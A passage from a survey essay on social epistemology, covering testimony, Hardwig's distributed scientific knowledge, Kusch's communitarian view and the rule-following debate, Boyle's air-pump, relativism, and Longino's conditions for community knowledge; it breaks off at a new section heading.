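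A defender of transmission can reply that the knowledge came from the biologists whose books Stella read, and that she passed it on much as a printed page would. On this revised view, someone in the chain must know, though not necessarily the last speaker. Another of Lackey's cases avoids this reply. An eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is normally right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and later tells Fred about it. The warning is a defeater for Persia, so she does not know that there was a badger. Fred has never heard of the warning and has good reason to trust her, and Lackey judges that he does know.

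Persia's case is less persuasive than Stella's. Anyone who agreed with Harman that Jill does not know the leader is dead, because of a false broadcast she never saw, might say the same about Fred and the doctor's warning. But the idea that hearers take over a speaker's evidence faces a separate problem. Suppose one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole the curry from a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells a third person only that there was exactly one thief. The third person is surely justified in believing this. But if he had taken over both detectives' evidence, his evidence would point to two different culprits.

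A reliable connection between the speaker's statement and the facts seems to matter most. Stella's statement has that connection through a textbook, whatever she privately believes.

### Hardwig's physicists

Someone still has to have the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considered what happens when that evidence is spread across several people. He began with the ordinary case, in which B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons for believing *p*. B may be unable to carry out A's inquiry, judge A's evidence, or even understand it. Hardwig argued that B's belief can still be rational, because otherwise the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

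Hardwig denied that B's reasons are evidence for *p*, because the case for *p* is no stronger after B finds out about A than it was before. That is true of the evidence A and B have between them, but B's own case for *p* does get stronger. Learning that a competent person has looked into something and reached a conclusion should usually make B more confident of it, just as a report of snow did. Hardwig allowed that philosophers might dispute the word "evidence", but his argument needed only the point that B's reasons depend on A's.

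Philosophers usually class Hardwig as a non-reductionist, but in his formula B has reasons for trusting A. He differs from a strict reductionist in allowing those reasons to come from other people. A patient can check on a cardiologist by asking other doctors, but the patient then relies on those doctors too.

Scientists are in the same position, even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, which are short-lived products of high-energy collisions. The published article had 99 authors. According to William Bugg, one of the physicists, making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups by region to examine more than two million photographs. They measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 involving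 charm. One group, which analysed about a third of the data, spent some 60 person-years on it. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

No one could have made this measurement alone. Bugg expected another team to produce a considerably better one within three years, so even a physicist who lived long enough to try would have had no reason to. A few people drafted the article, and the team then met to argue about the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

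Hardwig reduced the structure of such work to five people:

- A knows one fact, *m*.
- B knows another, *n*.
- C is aware that A knows *m*, and also knows that *m* implies *o*.
- D is aware that B knows *n* and C knows *o*, and also knows that these two facts together imply *p*.
- E is aware that D knows *p*.

Suppose A counts the charm events in the photographs, *m*, and B finds the number of photons that entered the detector, *n*. C corrects A's count for events that the cameras missed, which gives *o*. D uses *o* and *n* to work out *p*, how readily photons produce charmed particles. E reads the result. If nobody can check anyone else's part, who knows *p*?

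Hardwig gave two main answers. Either D and E know it vicariously, or only the community of all five knows it, so that D may say "we know" but not "I know". He thought the second might be easier to accept because it preserves the idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand it. In a footnote, he left a third answer to any "courageous enough epistemologist", that nobody knows it and that cooperative research of this kind produces no knowledge.

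The third answer would deprive science of much of what it is supposed to have discovered. The first is less strange than Hardwig made it sound. People know their date of birth without having the midwife's evidence. Hardwig worried that someone might then know that a quark is a fundamental particle without understanding what that means. But one can require D and E to understand *p* without requiring them to have the evidence for it. If knowledge does not require possession of the evidence, D can know that *p*, and the argument gives no reason to say that a group knows it as well. Whether groups can have beliefs of their own is a separate question.

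Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, distinguishes two reasons why scientists work in teams. Sometimes the work would take one person too long or cost too much, and sometimes it needs several kinds of expertise. In the first case, a member could check any particular colleague's work, given time, but in the second the member might not know how to check it.

Teams have since grown. In 2015 two collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, ATLAS and CMS, jointly published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The article had 5,154 authors, and the list of their names and institutions took up 24 of its 33 pages.

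Trust on this scale needs more support than the ordinary honesty of colleagues. Suppose a result depends on 100 separate pieces of work, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and any one mistake would spoil it. If nobody caught any mistakes, the result would be sound only about 37 per cent of the time. Physicists can do much better because they compare results that do not share the same weak points. ATLAS and CMS use detectors of different designs, and each measured the mass from two kinds of decay. A physicist who could not assess most of the work could still see that the four measurements roughly agreed.

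### Who answers for the result

Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla argue that a large collaboration may have no one who can explain and defend its result as a whole, and so no one who is accountable for it in the way that the author of a small study is. This could happen even if every member were honest and competent. Research involves many small decisions, such as which measurements to discard and how to classify doubtful cases, and these often depend on which mistakes would be worse. In a large collaboration, different people make these decisions in different places, often without recording why, and nobody can later separate the effects.

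A 1993 trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks listed 972 investigators in an appendix. Suppose some hospitals in such a trial recorded every doubtful case as a stroke, because they feared missing a side effect, while others recorded only clear cases. The total number of strokes would reflect both policies, and neither the statistician nor any of the doctors could say exactly what had been counted.

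The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Torsten Wilholt. Scientists have to balance the risk of a false positive against the risk of a false negative, and there is no single correct balance. Wilholt concludes that researchers who use a colleague's result rely on that colleague's judgement about which errors matter more, as well as on the colleague's skill and honesty.

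The assurance view holds that readers are justified in believing a claim because an author has taken responsibility for it. This is hard to apply to an article when none of its 5,154 authors could answer for all of it. A reliabilist can say that the article may still justify belief if the collaboration's methods usually give correct results. But a reader may find nobody who can explain why the team tolerated one kind of error and not another.

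## Knowledge as a status that a community grants

Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker, but both think the speaker could have known the same thing without telling anyone. Defenders of the constitutive claim deny this, because they hold that a belief nobody else accepts is at best a candidate for knowledge, much as a bill is not law until parliament passes it.

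Fuller wrote in 1987 that a claim needs certification before it passes as knowledge, which could be about public knowledge only. But according to Niiniluoto, Fuller went further the next year and treated having knowledge as ultimately a matter of having credibility. A scientist has credibility in this sense when colleagues cite her work or spend their own resources following it up. In *On regulating what is known*, Fuller (1987) also gave epistemologists a role in regulating the production of knowledge. This makes sense if groups turn claims into knowledge, since somebody then has to ask how such groups should work.

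Richard Rorty gave a more general argument in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979). He thought that philosophers since Locke had confused the causes of a belief with its justification. A red traffic light causes a driver to believe that the light is red, but it also causes a camera to record red, and the camera cannot justify what it records. For Rorty, justifying a belief means giving reasons to people who can accept or challenge them. He drew on Wilfrid Sellars, who wrote that when we call a state knowledge, "we are not giving an empirical description" of it (quoted in Koons 2021, *Knowledge as a collective status*). Sellars thought we are saying that the person can justify what she says. Rorty concluded that once we understand how people justify beliefs to each other, we understand knowledge, and do not need to explain it as an accurate picture of the world.

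Rorty's argument relies on the ordinary sense of "justify", so it will not persuade anyone who thinks a belief can have adequate support before somebody defends it. Kusch tries to answer this objection by arguing that the support itself depends on other people.

### Kusch's argument

Kusch set out his view in *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002), as a philosophical counterpart to the work of sociologists of science at Edinburgh. The argument, as Faulkner (2006) reconstructs it in *Kusch, "Knowledge by Agreement"*, starts from statements that make themselves true. When a registrar tells a couple that they are married, her saying so makes them married. Kusch holds that every social status arises in this way, from people declaring that someone has the status and treating them accordingly. This can happen without a ceremony. One of a group of friends can be its leader without ever being elected, because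 the others speak of her and treat her as one.

Kusch argues that knowledge is a status that a community grants. If one driver tells another that the bridge is closed, and the second agrees, the two form a very small community. By agreeing, they in effect declare themselves entitled to rely on the claim and committed to standing by it. Until someone agreed with him, the first driver could claim to know that the bridge was closed, but he could not have the status of knowing it. On this view, set out in *Testimony in communitarian epistemology* (2002), testimony creates knowledge rather than passing it on, and the primary holders of knowledge are communities, not individuals.

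The comparison with marriage explains the view but does not establish it. People can recognise that someone is the tallest person in the village, but their recognition does not make her the tallest. Knowledge might be more like being tallest than like being married. So Kusch needs a reason to think that a belief cannot be well founded unless a community treats it as well founded. His reason runs roughly as follows:

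1. A belief is justified only if the believer has correctly followed the relevant rules, such as the rules for weighing evidence.
2. Following a rule correctly is different from merely seeming to oneself to follow it.
3. Someone considered entirely alone has no standard apart from what seems right to him.
4. Only the agreement of a community supplies such a standard.
5. So a belief is justified if and only if the community believes that it is justified.

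The claims about the solitary person and the community come from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the argument is only as good as they are.

### Wittgenstein on following a rule

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues it correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000, and then add 4".

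Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982 by defining a function called quus, written ⊕:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so her answer should be 5. She cannot refute him by citing her past sums, because they fit both functions. She may say that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. She is disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition does not show which answer is correct.

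On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein gives up looking for a fact about a speaker alone that would settle whether she means addition by "plus". People say she does when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong. A person considered in isolation has no one to correct her. Wittgenstein made a related point about a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. The man can check today's sensation only against his memory of earlier ones, which Wittgenstein compared to verifying a newspaper story by buying more copies of the same paper. Whatever seems right to the man will therefore count as right.

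Kusch defends Kripke's reading and adds that rules do not settle new cases in advance. In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, he explains that people apply a rule to a new case by judging which earlier examples it most resembles. When electric scooters appeared, for instance, a park's old ban on vehicles did not settle whether it covered them. Somebody had to decide, and others had to go along with it.

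But communities are finite too. People have added only finitely many pairs of numbers, so everything they have done also fits some function that differs from addition for pairs no one has added yet. Faulkner objects that agreement shows only that the community thinks it is following the rule. Kusch answers that no one can have a better standard than what seems right to almost everyone. But if the best available standard is good enough for a community, it is not obvious why a solitary person's best standard is not good enough for him. The castaway can check his tide records by a second method and discover that he was wrong.

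Even if rules exist only in communities, that does not mean a community has to approve each application of a rule. Checkmate would not exist without chess players, yet two beginners can play on without noticing that one of them has been checkmated. Kusch could answer that the position is checkmate because other players would call it that if they looked. This is plausible, but it weakens his view considerably, because the midwife could then know the date of birth before anyone had agreed with her.

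### Boyle, Hobbes and the air-pump

Historical work also supports the view. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) describes how Robert Boyle established facts about air in experiments around 1660. Robert Hooke had built him a pump that drew the air out of a large glass globe. When Boyle put a barometer inside and worked the pump, the mercury in the tube fell almost to the level of the mercury in the dish. He took this to show that air pressure had been holding the mercury up.

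Few people could see this for themselves, because the pumps were expensive, unreliable and very rare. Boyle and his colleagues at the Royal Society needed a way to get everyone to accept what only a few people had seen. They performed experiments in front of members, and witnesses signed a register of what they had observed. Boyle also wrote long reports, with detailed engravings and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could feel almost as if they had been in the room. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing.

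Thomas Hobbes rejected the whole procedure. He argued that the pump leaked, so the globe was never empty. He complained that the experimenters were a private club that chose whom to admit, and that their agreement was therefore not public. He also thought that natural philosophy should demonstrate its conclusions from causes, with the certainty of geometry, which no number of signatures could provide. Experiments could not resolve the dispute, because Hobbes and the experimenters disagreed about what an experiment can establish.

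Repeating Boyle's air-pump experiments raised a similar problem. Christiaan Huygens built a pump in the Netherlands and found that a column of water cleared of air bubbles stayed up when it should have fallen. Huygens thought this showed that his pump was working well, but Boyle suspected a leak. To tell who was right, they needed to know which pump was good, but the usual test of a pump was whether it gave the right results. Shapin and Schaffer concluded that "it is ourselves and not reality that is responsible for what we know".

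Their book belongs to the sociology of scientific knowledge, which David Bloor and Barry Barnes helped to found at Edinburgh. Bloor argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. This rule is sensible because a historian who assumes that Boyle won because he was right will not ask why his contemporaries believed him. Barnes and Bloor also denied that any standards are really rational, as opposed to locally accepted. That does not follow from the rule, since an optician can explain good and bad eyesight by the same laws of optics and still tell them apart.

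Kusch reports another argument, which he heard in conversations with sociologists. They argue that studying science without absolute standards has worked so well that such standards probably do not exist. But a method can succeed by ignoring something that exists. A blind drug trial, for example, works because the doctors do not know which patients took the drug, even though some of them did. Niiniluoto similarly complains that Bruno Latour's studies of laboratories slide from not assuming that science is rational to assuming that it is not.

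The air-pump case is strong evidence that people have to make public knowledge, using rules they invented and could have designed differently. It is weaker evidence about Boyle's own knowledge. He watched the mercury fall, and he almost certainly knew it had fallen before anyone signed the register. The witnesses also supplied evidence, since several people are less likely than one to misread a barometer. They would have signed a different report if the mercury had stayed up, so what they knew depended at least partly on what the mercury did.

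### What it is for a group to believe something

If communities can know things, they presumably also have beliefs. On the simplest account, a group believes something when all or most of its members do, but this would also give beliefs to any accidental collection of people, such as the passengers on a bus, who all believe that Paris is in France. Margaret Gilbert requires joint acceptance. On the definition Niiniluoto quotes, the members have each openly expressed their willingness to accept a proposition *p* together as a body, and this is common knowledge among them. A hiring committee can jointly accept that one candidate is the best even if several members privately prefer another.

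As Gilbert points out, joint commitments bring obligations. Koons gives the example of lunch at a café. If someone agrees to meet a friend there and then changes his mind, the friend is entitled to rebuke him, but nobody is entitled to do so if he had planned to go alone.

Tuomela's model of operative members suits large communities better, because most people need not take part in forming the group's view. Slightly simplified, a group believes *p* when:

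1. the operative members all believe *p*, and mutually believe that they do;
2. the other members tend to accept *p* tacitly, on the operative members' authority;
3. the whole group mutually believes that the other members do this.

A panel of specialists may come to believe that a vaccine is safe, and other doctors may accept this because the panel does. Mutual belief could in principle continue through endless levels, with everyone believing that everyone believes that everyone believes it. Tuomela stops after a finite number of levels and requires only that people be disposed to go further.

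These accounts do not by themselves support Kusch. For Niiniluoto, a group knows that *p* if it believes *p*, *p* is true, and the group has a justification for it. A group, like a person, could then believe something, in Gilbert's sense or Tuomela's, without knowing it. Kusch's claim that agreement also supplies the justification still depends on the argument about rules.

### When other people refuse to agree

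Kusch holds that being justified in a belief means being able to convince others of it. Faulkner points out that people can win agreement without good arguments, and that good arguments sometimes fail to convince. For example, a salesman who charms his customers into believing that his car is reliable does not thereby know that it is.

Faulkner's own example is a jar of beer. He only has to look to know that it is in front of him. He then suggests a defence on Kusch's behalf: if someone else denied that the beer was there, the denial would be a defeater, so Faulkner must be able to convince others to keep his knowledge, and whatever he needs to keep it, he also needs to get it. Faulkner replies that if the other person will not listen to reason, he can dismiss the denial and still know that the beer is there.

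Another step in the defence is weak, because someone may need to be able to answer a challenge once it comes even if they did not need that ability before. A tenant who rented her flat without a lawyer may need one to keep it after she receives an eviction notice.

Kusch would say that Faulkner assumes a standard of reasonableness above all communities, which the argument about rules was meant to exclude. He might add that other people are the best judges of whether a refusal is unreasonable. They often are, and Faulkner could call in the neighbours, but they would help him by looking at the table.

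### Who certifies the certifiers

If a belief is justified only when the community believes that it is justified, members who ask whether it is justified seem to be asking only what the other members think. A jury could not reach a sensible verdict if each juror just tried to guess how the rest would vote. Scientists who assess a claim look at data and methods, which suggests that they take justification to be something other than their own acceptance.

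This sort of circle is sometimes harmless. Banknotes are money because people treat them as money, and each person only needs to expect others to keep doing so. Kusch can also say that scientists compare a new claim with examples their community accepted earlier, so they don't rely only on one another. But then we can ask what justified those examples. Crispin Wright raised a version of this regress against relativists. If a judgement is true only relative to certain principles, those principles are presumably true only relative to further principles, and so on without end.

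Kusch accepts that there is a regress but denies that it is harmful. Each generation judges by precedents inherited from earlier judgements, and there was no absolute beginning. English courts also rely on precedent, and a judge can decide a case without tracing the law back to its origin. The regress would trouble only someone who wanted an ultimate justification, which Kusch thinks nobody can have.

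This explains how a community can go on making judgements, but not why anyone should trust those judgements. Astrologers also have centuries of precedents. Most people would say that astronomy differs from astrology because its predictions come true. Kusch can say so too, but only by the standards of communities that care about successful prediction.

### Relativism

Kusch accepts this consequence. In *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, he says the central principle of relativism is that a belief is justified, or is knowledge, only relative to epistemic standards. On this view, a toxicologist might gain knowledge by moving from Montana to California with the same data.

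One of Paul Boghossian's objections to relativism in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) concerns Otto, who believes in ghosts. Boghossian argues that calling Otto's belief unjustified means saying he ought not to hold it. If relativists instead say "according to the standards I accept, Otto's belief is unjustified", they merely describe some standards, and Otto himself could agree. Kusch replies that relativists need not rewrite the sentence. It has meaning only because a community has standards, but the speaker does not have to mention them, just as a football referee who shouts "offside" is not making a statement about the rulebook.

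Boghossian also finds it very hard to see how people could be relativists about the standards they themselves use. Someone who thinks her standards are no more correct than the ones she rejects seems to have no reason to keep them. Kusch answers that relativists deny only that standards can be ranked from a neutral position. He says they do not consider all standards equally valid, and can still defend their own standards by using them. Boghossian agrees that people may rely on the standards they already have until they meet an alternative impressive enough to raise real doubts. Bloor retorts that people with other standards can claim the same right.

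Boghossian and Kusch disagree about Cardinal Bellarmine, who relied on scripture in opposing the view that the Earth moves. Boghossian argues that it would have been arbitrary to treat scripture as a basic authority about the heavens but not about nearby objects, especially as Bellarmine used his own eyes to see that the Sun was shining. Kusch replies that the distinction was not arbitrary at the time, because the accepted physics gave the heavens different laws and nobody could observe the Earth's motion. Kusch seems right about Bellarmine's reasons, but coherent standards can still lead people to false conclusions.

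Philosophers were still arguing about this in 2026. A report on the humanities, co-written by Boghossian, had called the case against relativism about knowledge "overwhelming". Leiter (2026) objected in *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* that several eminent philosophers have held views close to relativism. Hartry Field, for example, denies that epistemic norms can be correct or incorrect, although some serve people's goals better than others. Boghossian replied that the report criticised only the view that epistemic values always depend on political or moral ones. Kusch's view is broader, since a community's standards need not be political or moral.

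### A community that is wrong

In the late 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, made doctors and students who had handled corpses wash their hands before they assisted at births. Koons recounts that deaths among mothers fell by 90 per cent. The medical establishment still rejected his theory, and handwashing took more than twenty years to become standard practice. If a belief is justified only when the community believes it is justified, Semmelweis was not justified in believing that handwashing saved lives.

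Kusch can say that the doctors who rejected the theory were wrong by present standards, and that calling them wrong today can mean no more than that. But patients died of what was on the doctors' hands, whatever standards anyone used. The fall in deaths also seems to have been good evidence in the 1840s, before the profession accepted it.

Kusch held that someone who calls her own belief knowledge before others share it is predicting how they will receive it. Koons also objects that this would mean nobody can ever be the first to know anything. It also seems possible to know something while expecting that others will never accept it, as members of an oppressed group may know of an injustice that the rest of society will always deny.

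Kusch later described his book in *Social Epistemology* as "a little too quick and programmatic" and admitted that he had adopted some of the sociologists' views too uncritically. He still held that knowledge is a social kind, but wrote that to attribute knowledge is "(usually)" to attribute a social status.

Koons keeps the idea that knowledge is a collective status but drops the requirement that others agree. In his view, saying that someone knows something means saying that the whole community ought to accept it, whether or not it will. He draws an analogy with an organisation that elects Smith as its leader at a meeting without a quorum. Everyone may treat Smith as the leader, but the election was invalid, and a member who counted the people in the room is entitled to say so under rules that the whole organisation accepts. Semmelweis could similarly have appealed to standards of evidence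 that his colleagues shared.

This position is easier to defend than Kusch's, but it makes certification much less important. The member who counted heads needed the organisation's rules but not its approval. Koons also says that the practice of evaluating beliefs aims at truth as well as agreement, and that it malfunctions when it maintains agreement on something false. If so, agreement cannot be what makes a belief well founded.

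Koons takes a further example from Bird, in which a Dr N. publishes a discovery that attracts little attention. N. dies, and everyone forgets the result until a Professor O. finds the article and cites it. Bird and Koons both hold that the discovery was part of scientific knowledge throughout. A journal had at least accepted N.'s article. But even if N. had never submitted it, the discovery could still have met Koons's conditions for knowledge, because the evidence would have satisfied standards that other scientists shared.

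## Criticism by others as the source of objectivity

Semmelweis's colleagues agreed with one another and were wrong. Some philosophers conclude that agreement alone doesn't certify an opinion as knowledge, but still think an opinion must survive other people's criticism to count as knowledge. In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino (2001) describes knowledge as a status, much as Kusch does, but she sets conditions that a community can fail to meet however firmly its members agree.

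### Mill and Peirce

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that nobody should suppress an opinion, because everyone makes mistakes and the suppressed opinion may be true. Even if the accepted opinion is true, it is probably not the whole truth, and people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. Most of Mill's examples concern religion and politics, but he also mentions disputes in astronomy and chemistry. Longino thinks he meant the argument to cover every kind of knowledge.

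Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, went further in 1878, defining truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". This could mean that agreement makes an opinion true, or that the facts will eventually lead all investigators to agree, and Longino finds passages in Peirce that support each reading. Both readings concern the agreement investigators would reach in the end, so the agreement of Viennese doctors in 1850 did not guarantee that they were right. Karl Popper later put criticism at the centre of scientific method, and doubted that a Robinson Crusoe with nobody to check his results could do science.

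Mill and Peirce both start from the fact that people make mistakes. That makes criticism useful, but someone who could have been mistaken may still be right and have excellent evidence. Longino argues that even careful observation and flawless logic leave a gap that only other people can fill.

### What connects data to a hypothesis

Longino first set out her argument in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She called her view contextual empiricism, and later critical contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because she takes observation and experiment to be the firmest grounds for judging a theory. But as Longino explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, data and hypotheses usually describe different things. Scientists may use a correlation as evidence for a cause, or signals in a detector as evidence for particles that nobody can see. More than one hypothesis can therefore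 fit the same data, which philosophers call underdetermination.

People close the gap with background assumptions. A wet pavement, for example, is evidence of rain only if nobody has been washing the street. Longino's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Data support a hypothesis only given background assumptions that connect the two.
2. People with different assumptions can take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses.
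3. Some of these assumptions have no evidence behind them, and may reflect a scientist's own preferences or the values of the surrounding society.
4. People tend not to notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.
5. So only criticism from people with different assumptions can stop such preferences from deciding what a community believes.

General standards may not close the gap, because people can have reasons to prefer different ones. Thomas Kuhn listed several that scientists use to choose between theories, including accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories in other fields. Longino compares his list with the qualities that feminist scientists have looked for in theories, which include novelty and the recognition of many kinds of cause. Only agreement with the data is on both lists. Consistency with accepted theories is sensible to want if those theories were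 well tested, but someone who suspects that they reflect the exclusion of women has a reason to prefer novelty.

Longino thinks evidence still matters, because people can describe the data separately from the hypothesis and the assumptions. Two archaeologists who disagree about human evolution can agree that a chipped stone was lying beside a skeleton. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, contrasts her with Kuhn and others who held that observations depend so heavily on theory that supporters of rival theories cannot settle their dispute by appealing to the facts.

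### Chipped stones and human evolution

One of Longino's main cases concerns chipped stones used as evidence about human origins. Many accounts gave the leading role to men who hunted, holding that making weapons and hunting together had favoured upright walking, larger brains and the use of tools. In the 1970s other anthropologists proposed that women who gathered plants had played the leading role. Both sides could cite the same stones, either as weapons made by male hunters or as tools that women used to dig up and prepare plants, because nothing about the stones shows who used them. Researchers who took it for granted that men's activities drove evolution had little reason to notice the assumption until others started from a different one.

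The same problem arises in interpreting graves. National Geographic's *Prehistoric female hunter discovery upends gender role assumptions* describes a review of 429 burials by the archaeologist Randall Haas and his colleagues. They found that 11 of the 27 people of known sex buried with hunting tools were female. A stone point in a woman's grave might be her own or the weapon that killed her, but Haas points out that men's graves have similar uncertainties. An archaeologist who treats the points as tools in men's graves and as murder weapons in women's is relying on an assumption about the sexes.

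The critics faced criticism too. A 2023 study, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The roles of men and women in hunting revisited* (2023), found that women hunted in 79 per cent of 63 foraging societies. In *Is "Man the Hunter" a Myth?*, Stewart-Williams recounts a reply by Vivek Venkataraman and others, who argued that women sometimes hunt but that the study greatly overstated how often.

The history of this debate supports Longino's first two steps better than her last one. In *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter*, Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues show that anthropologists were criticising parts of the hunting story well before the 1970s. In 1957 Sherwood Washburn argued against the popular idea that humans descended from violent killer apes, saying that early human ancestors were more likely to have been prey than predators. The 1968 conference volume *Man the Hunter* itself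 reported that hunter-gatherers often depended heavily on plants gathered by women. So people inside a field can expose some of its assumptions with ordinary evidence, although newcomers with different assumptions may do it sooner and more thoroughly.

### Longino's four conditions

Criticism achieves little if nobody hears it or has to answer it. Longino therefore sets four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus qualifies as knowledge:

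1. It must have recognised venues, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. It must do more than tolerate its critics. Its beliefs must change over time in response to them.
3. It must have public standards by which anyone can judge theories and observations. These standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. Its members must have equal intellectual authority, in the sense that consensus must not result from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters. Longino later called this tempered equality.

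The third condition requires scientists to answer relevant criticism but allows them to ignore the rest. An astronomer has to respond to someone who says her telescope distorts the image, but not to someone who says her discovery will be bad for tourism.

These conditions let Longino say, as Kusch cannot, that the consensus against Semmelweis was not knowledge, because the doctors did not change their beliefs in response to good evidence.

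### Truth or fair procedure

A community could meet all four conditions and still agree on something false. Philip Kitcher argued in the 1990s that Longino identifies truth with a kind of acceptance and so ends up with relativism. Wray replies that this misreads her. Longino thinks that people choose how to classify things, but that their descriptions can then be right or wrong. For example, geographers could draw the line between hills and mountains at any height, but they could then be wrong about which side a particular peak falls on.

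Longino's account in the 1990s left truth out of the definition of knowledge. Wray defends this by arguing that scientists express much of what they know in models, such as the wire model of DNA, which are neither true nor false. On this account, a model counts as knowledge if it has withstood criticism from a variety of perspectives and helps people carry out practical projects. Kitcher (2002) seems right to answer, in *The Third Way*, that a scientist can always state how closely and in what respects a model fits the world, and that this statement is true or false.

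Longino's later account is less exposed to the objection. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she requires that what people know "conform" to its object, as a true statement, an accurate map or a well-fitting model does. On this account, a community that agrees on a falsehood after fair debate lacks knowledge.

But if conformity to the world is a separate requirement, it is less clear what the four conditions add. They may matter because communities that meet them reach the truth more often. A reliabilist could accept this, but it is a factual claim and needs evidence. Wray cites research by the sociologist Joseph Ben-David suggesting that universities in decentralised systems respond more readily to criticism and new ideas. This is some support, though a responsive community could also quickly take up false ideas. Alternatively, the conditions may matter whether or not they lead to truth. They then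 look like rules of fair debate, and it is hard to see why fair debate should be part of what knowledge is.

Louise Antony objected that talking to other people can strengthen a bias as easily as remove it. Wray replied that Longino endorses only interaction that meets her conditions. This is correct, but it does not show that meeting the conditions removes bias.

### Cranks and manufactured doubt

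The fourth condition has attracted the most suspicion. Alvin Goldman called it a mistake and pointed out that Longino herself had limited equality to "qualified practitioners". Longino explains that she means to require including people, but not treating the untrained as equal authorities on everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a critic can also lose equal standing by failing to respond to criticism. For example, if a man presents a design for a perpetual motion machine, physicists should explain what is wrong with it, but they need not listen again if he ignores the explanation and comes back with the same design.

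This works less well against people who set out to create doubt. Opponents of limits on fossil fuels, for example, have exploited the complexity of climate research to make the public doubt its conclusions. A well-funded campaign can keep raising new objections instead of repeating old ones. Suppose ten people each write one new objection every working day, and a proper reply to each takes a researcher two days. Answering them all would keep twenty researchers busy full time.

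*Feminism and Philosophy of Science* (Potter 2006) describes a test from Elizabeth Anderson that may help here. She thinks moral and political values may guide research as long as they do not drive it to a conclusion chosen in advance. Her example is a book on the part Jews played in the Atlantic slave trade, which left out evidence that they had behaved no differently from others with the same opportunity to profit. She judged that the book did not count as inquiry because it was rigged. A campaign that would deny climate change whatever the data showed fails the same test.

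The scientists whose views are being criticised will usually have to apply the test themselves. They may sincerely believe that a critic has ignored their replies when in fact the replies were poor. Longino is better placed than Kusch to deal with this problem, because the public standards give outsiders a way to check, at least in principle. But a community can't use the fourth condition to decide which critics to stop answering unless its members can already recognise a good answer.

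### Whether any real community qualifies

Scientific communities have often broken these rules. Thompson, in *The Deep Sociality of Science*, says that the historical exclusion of people by gender, race and ethnicity violated the fourth condition. In the debate about hunting, according to IAI's *The myth of man the hunter*, critics in the 1970s often published in new feminist journals such as *Signs* rather than in the leading anthropology journals. This gave them a venue, but many of the people they were criticising could easily ignore it.

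If knowledge required full compliance with these conditions, nineteenth-century chemists would not have known that water contains hydrogen and oxygen, since their profession excluded nearly all women. Lee and Schunn describe the conditions as ideals, which communities can meet to different degrees. This is more plausible, but it leaves open how far short a community can fall before its consensus stops being knowledge. Longino can add that only the relevant perspectives need to be included. Excluding women probably damaged theories about early families more than it damaged the chemistry of water. But a community often cannot tell which perspectives are relevant until someone who holds one has joined it.

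Kitcher thinks Longino treats two different harms of exclusion as one. The first is that the correct hypothesis can go unproposed because it would have occurred only to the people who were left out. Before women entered primatology in large numbers in the 1970s, for instance, researchers studied dominance mainly through fights between males. Female primatologists then showed that apparently subordinate males could father many offspring by befriending females. The second harm is that accepted results can be correct but serve only some people's interests, as when medical researchers neglect infectious diseases that kill people in poor countries. Only the first harm gives a reason to doubt what scientists say they know. It calls for more varied researchers, while the second calls for changes in who decides what to fund.

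Recruiting more varied researchers may not be enough. In *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Bueter (2024) argues that institutions must also make sure newcomers get a fair hearing, a requirement close to Longino's second condition.

### Nelson on communities as knowers

Lynn Hankinson Nelson made a stronger claim in 1990. She drew on W. V. O. Quine, who held that people test their beliefs against experience as a connected whole. Nelson argued that this whole includes a community's theories, observations and values, which together determine what counts as evidence. She reasoned that because there is no evidence outside such a shared system, the community is the primary knower, and an individual's knowledge depends on what the community knows and values.

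Her conclusion does not follow from the claim about evidence. Words have meaning only within a shared language, yet one person can use them to say something nobody has said before. Similarly, a midwife looks at the clock herself, even though she relies on a shared system for telling the time.

Longino also denies that the community is a knower. Wray quotes her remark that "without individuals there could be no knowledge", which she makes because individuals do the observing and think of the new ideas. She holds that knowledge is social because of how people deal with one another, and that treating the community as one large knower hides this. Miriam Solomon, who thinks a community can be rational even when its members are not, finds Longino's view too individualistic. Wray answers that a scientist can ask herself whether she has responded to her critics, but may not find out until much later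 whether the community chose well.

### Goldman and Kitcher on individual reasoning

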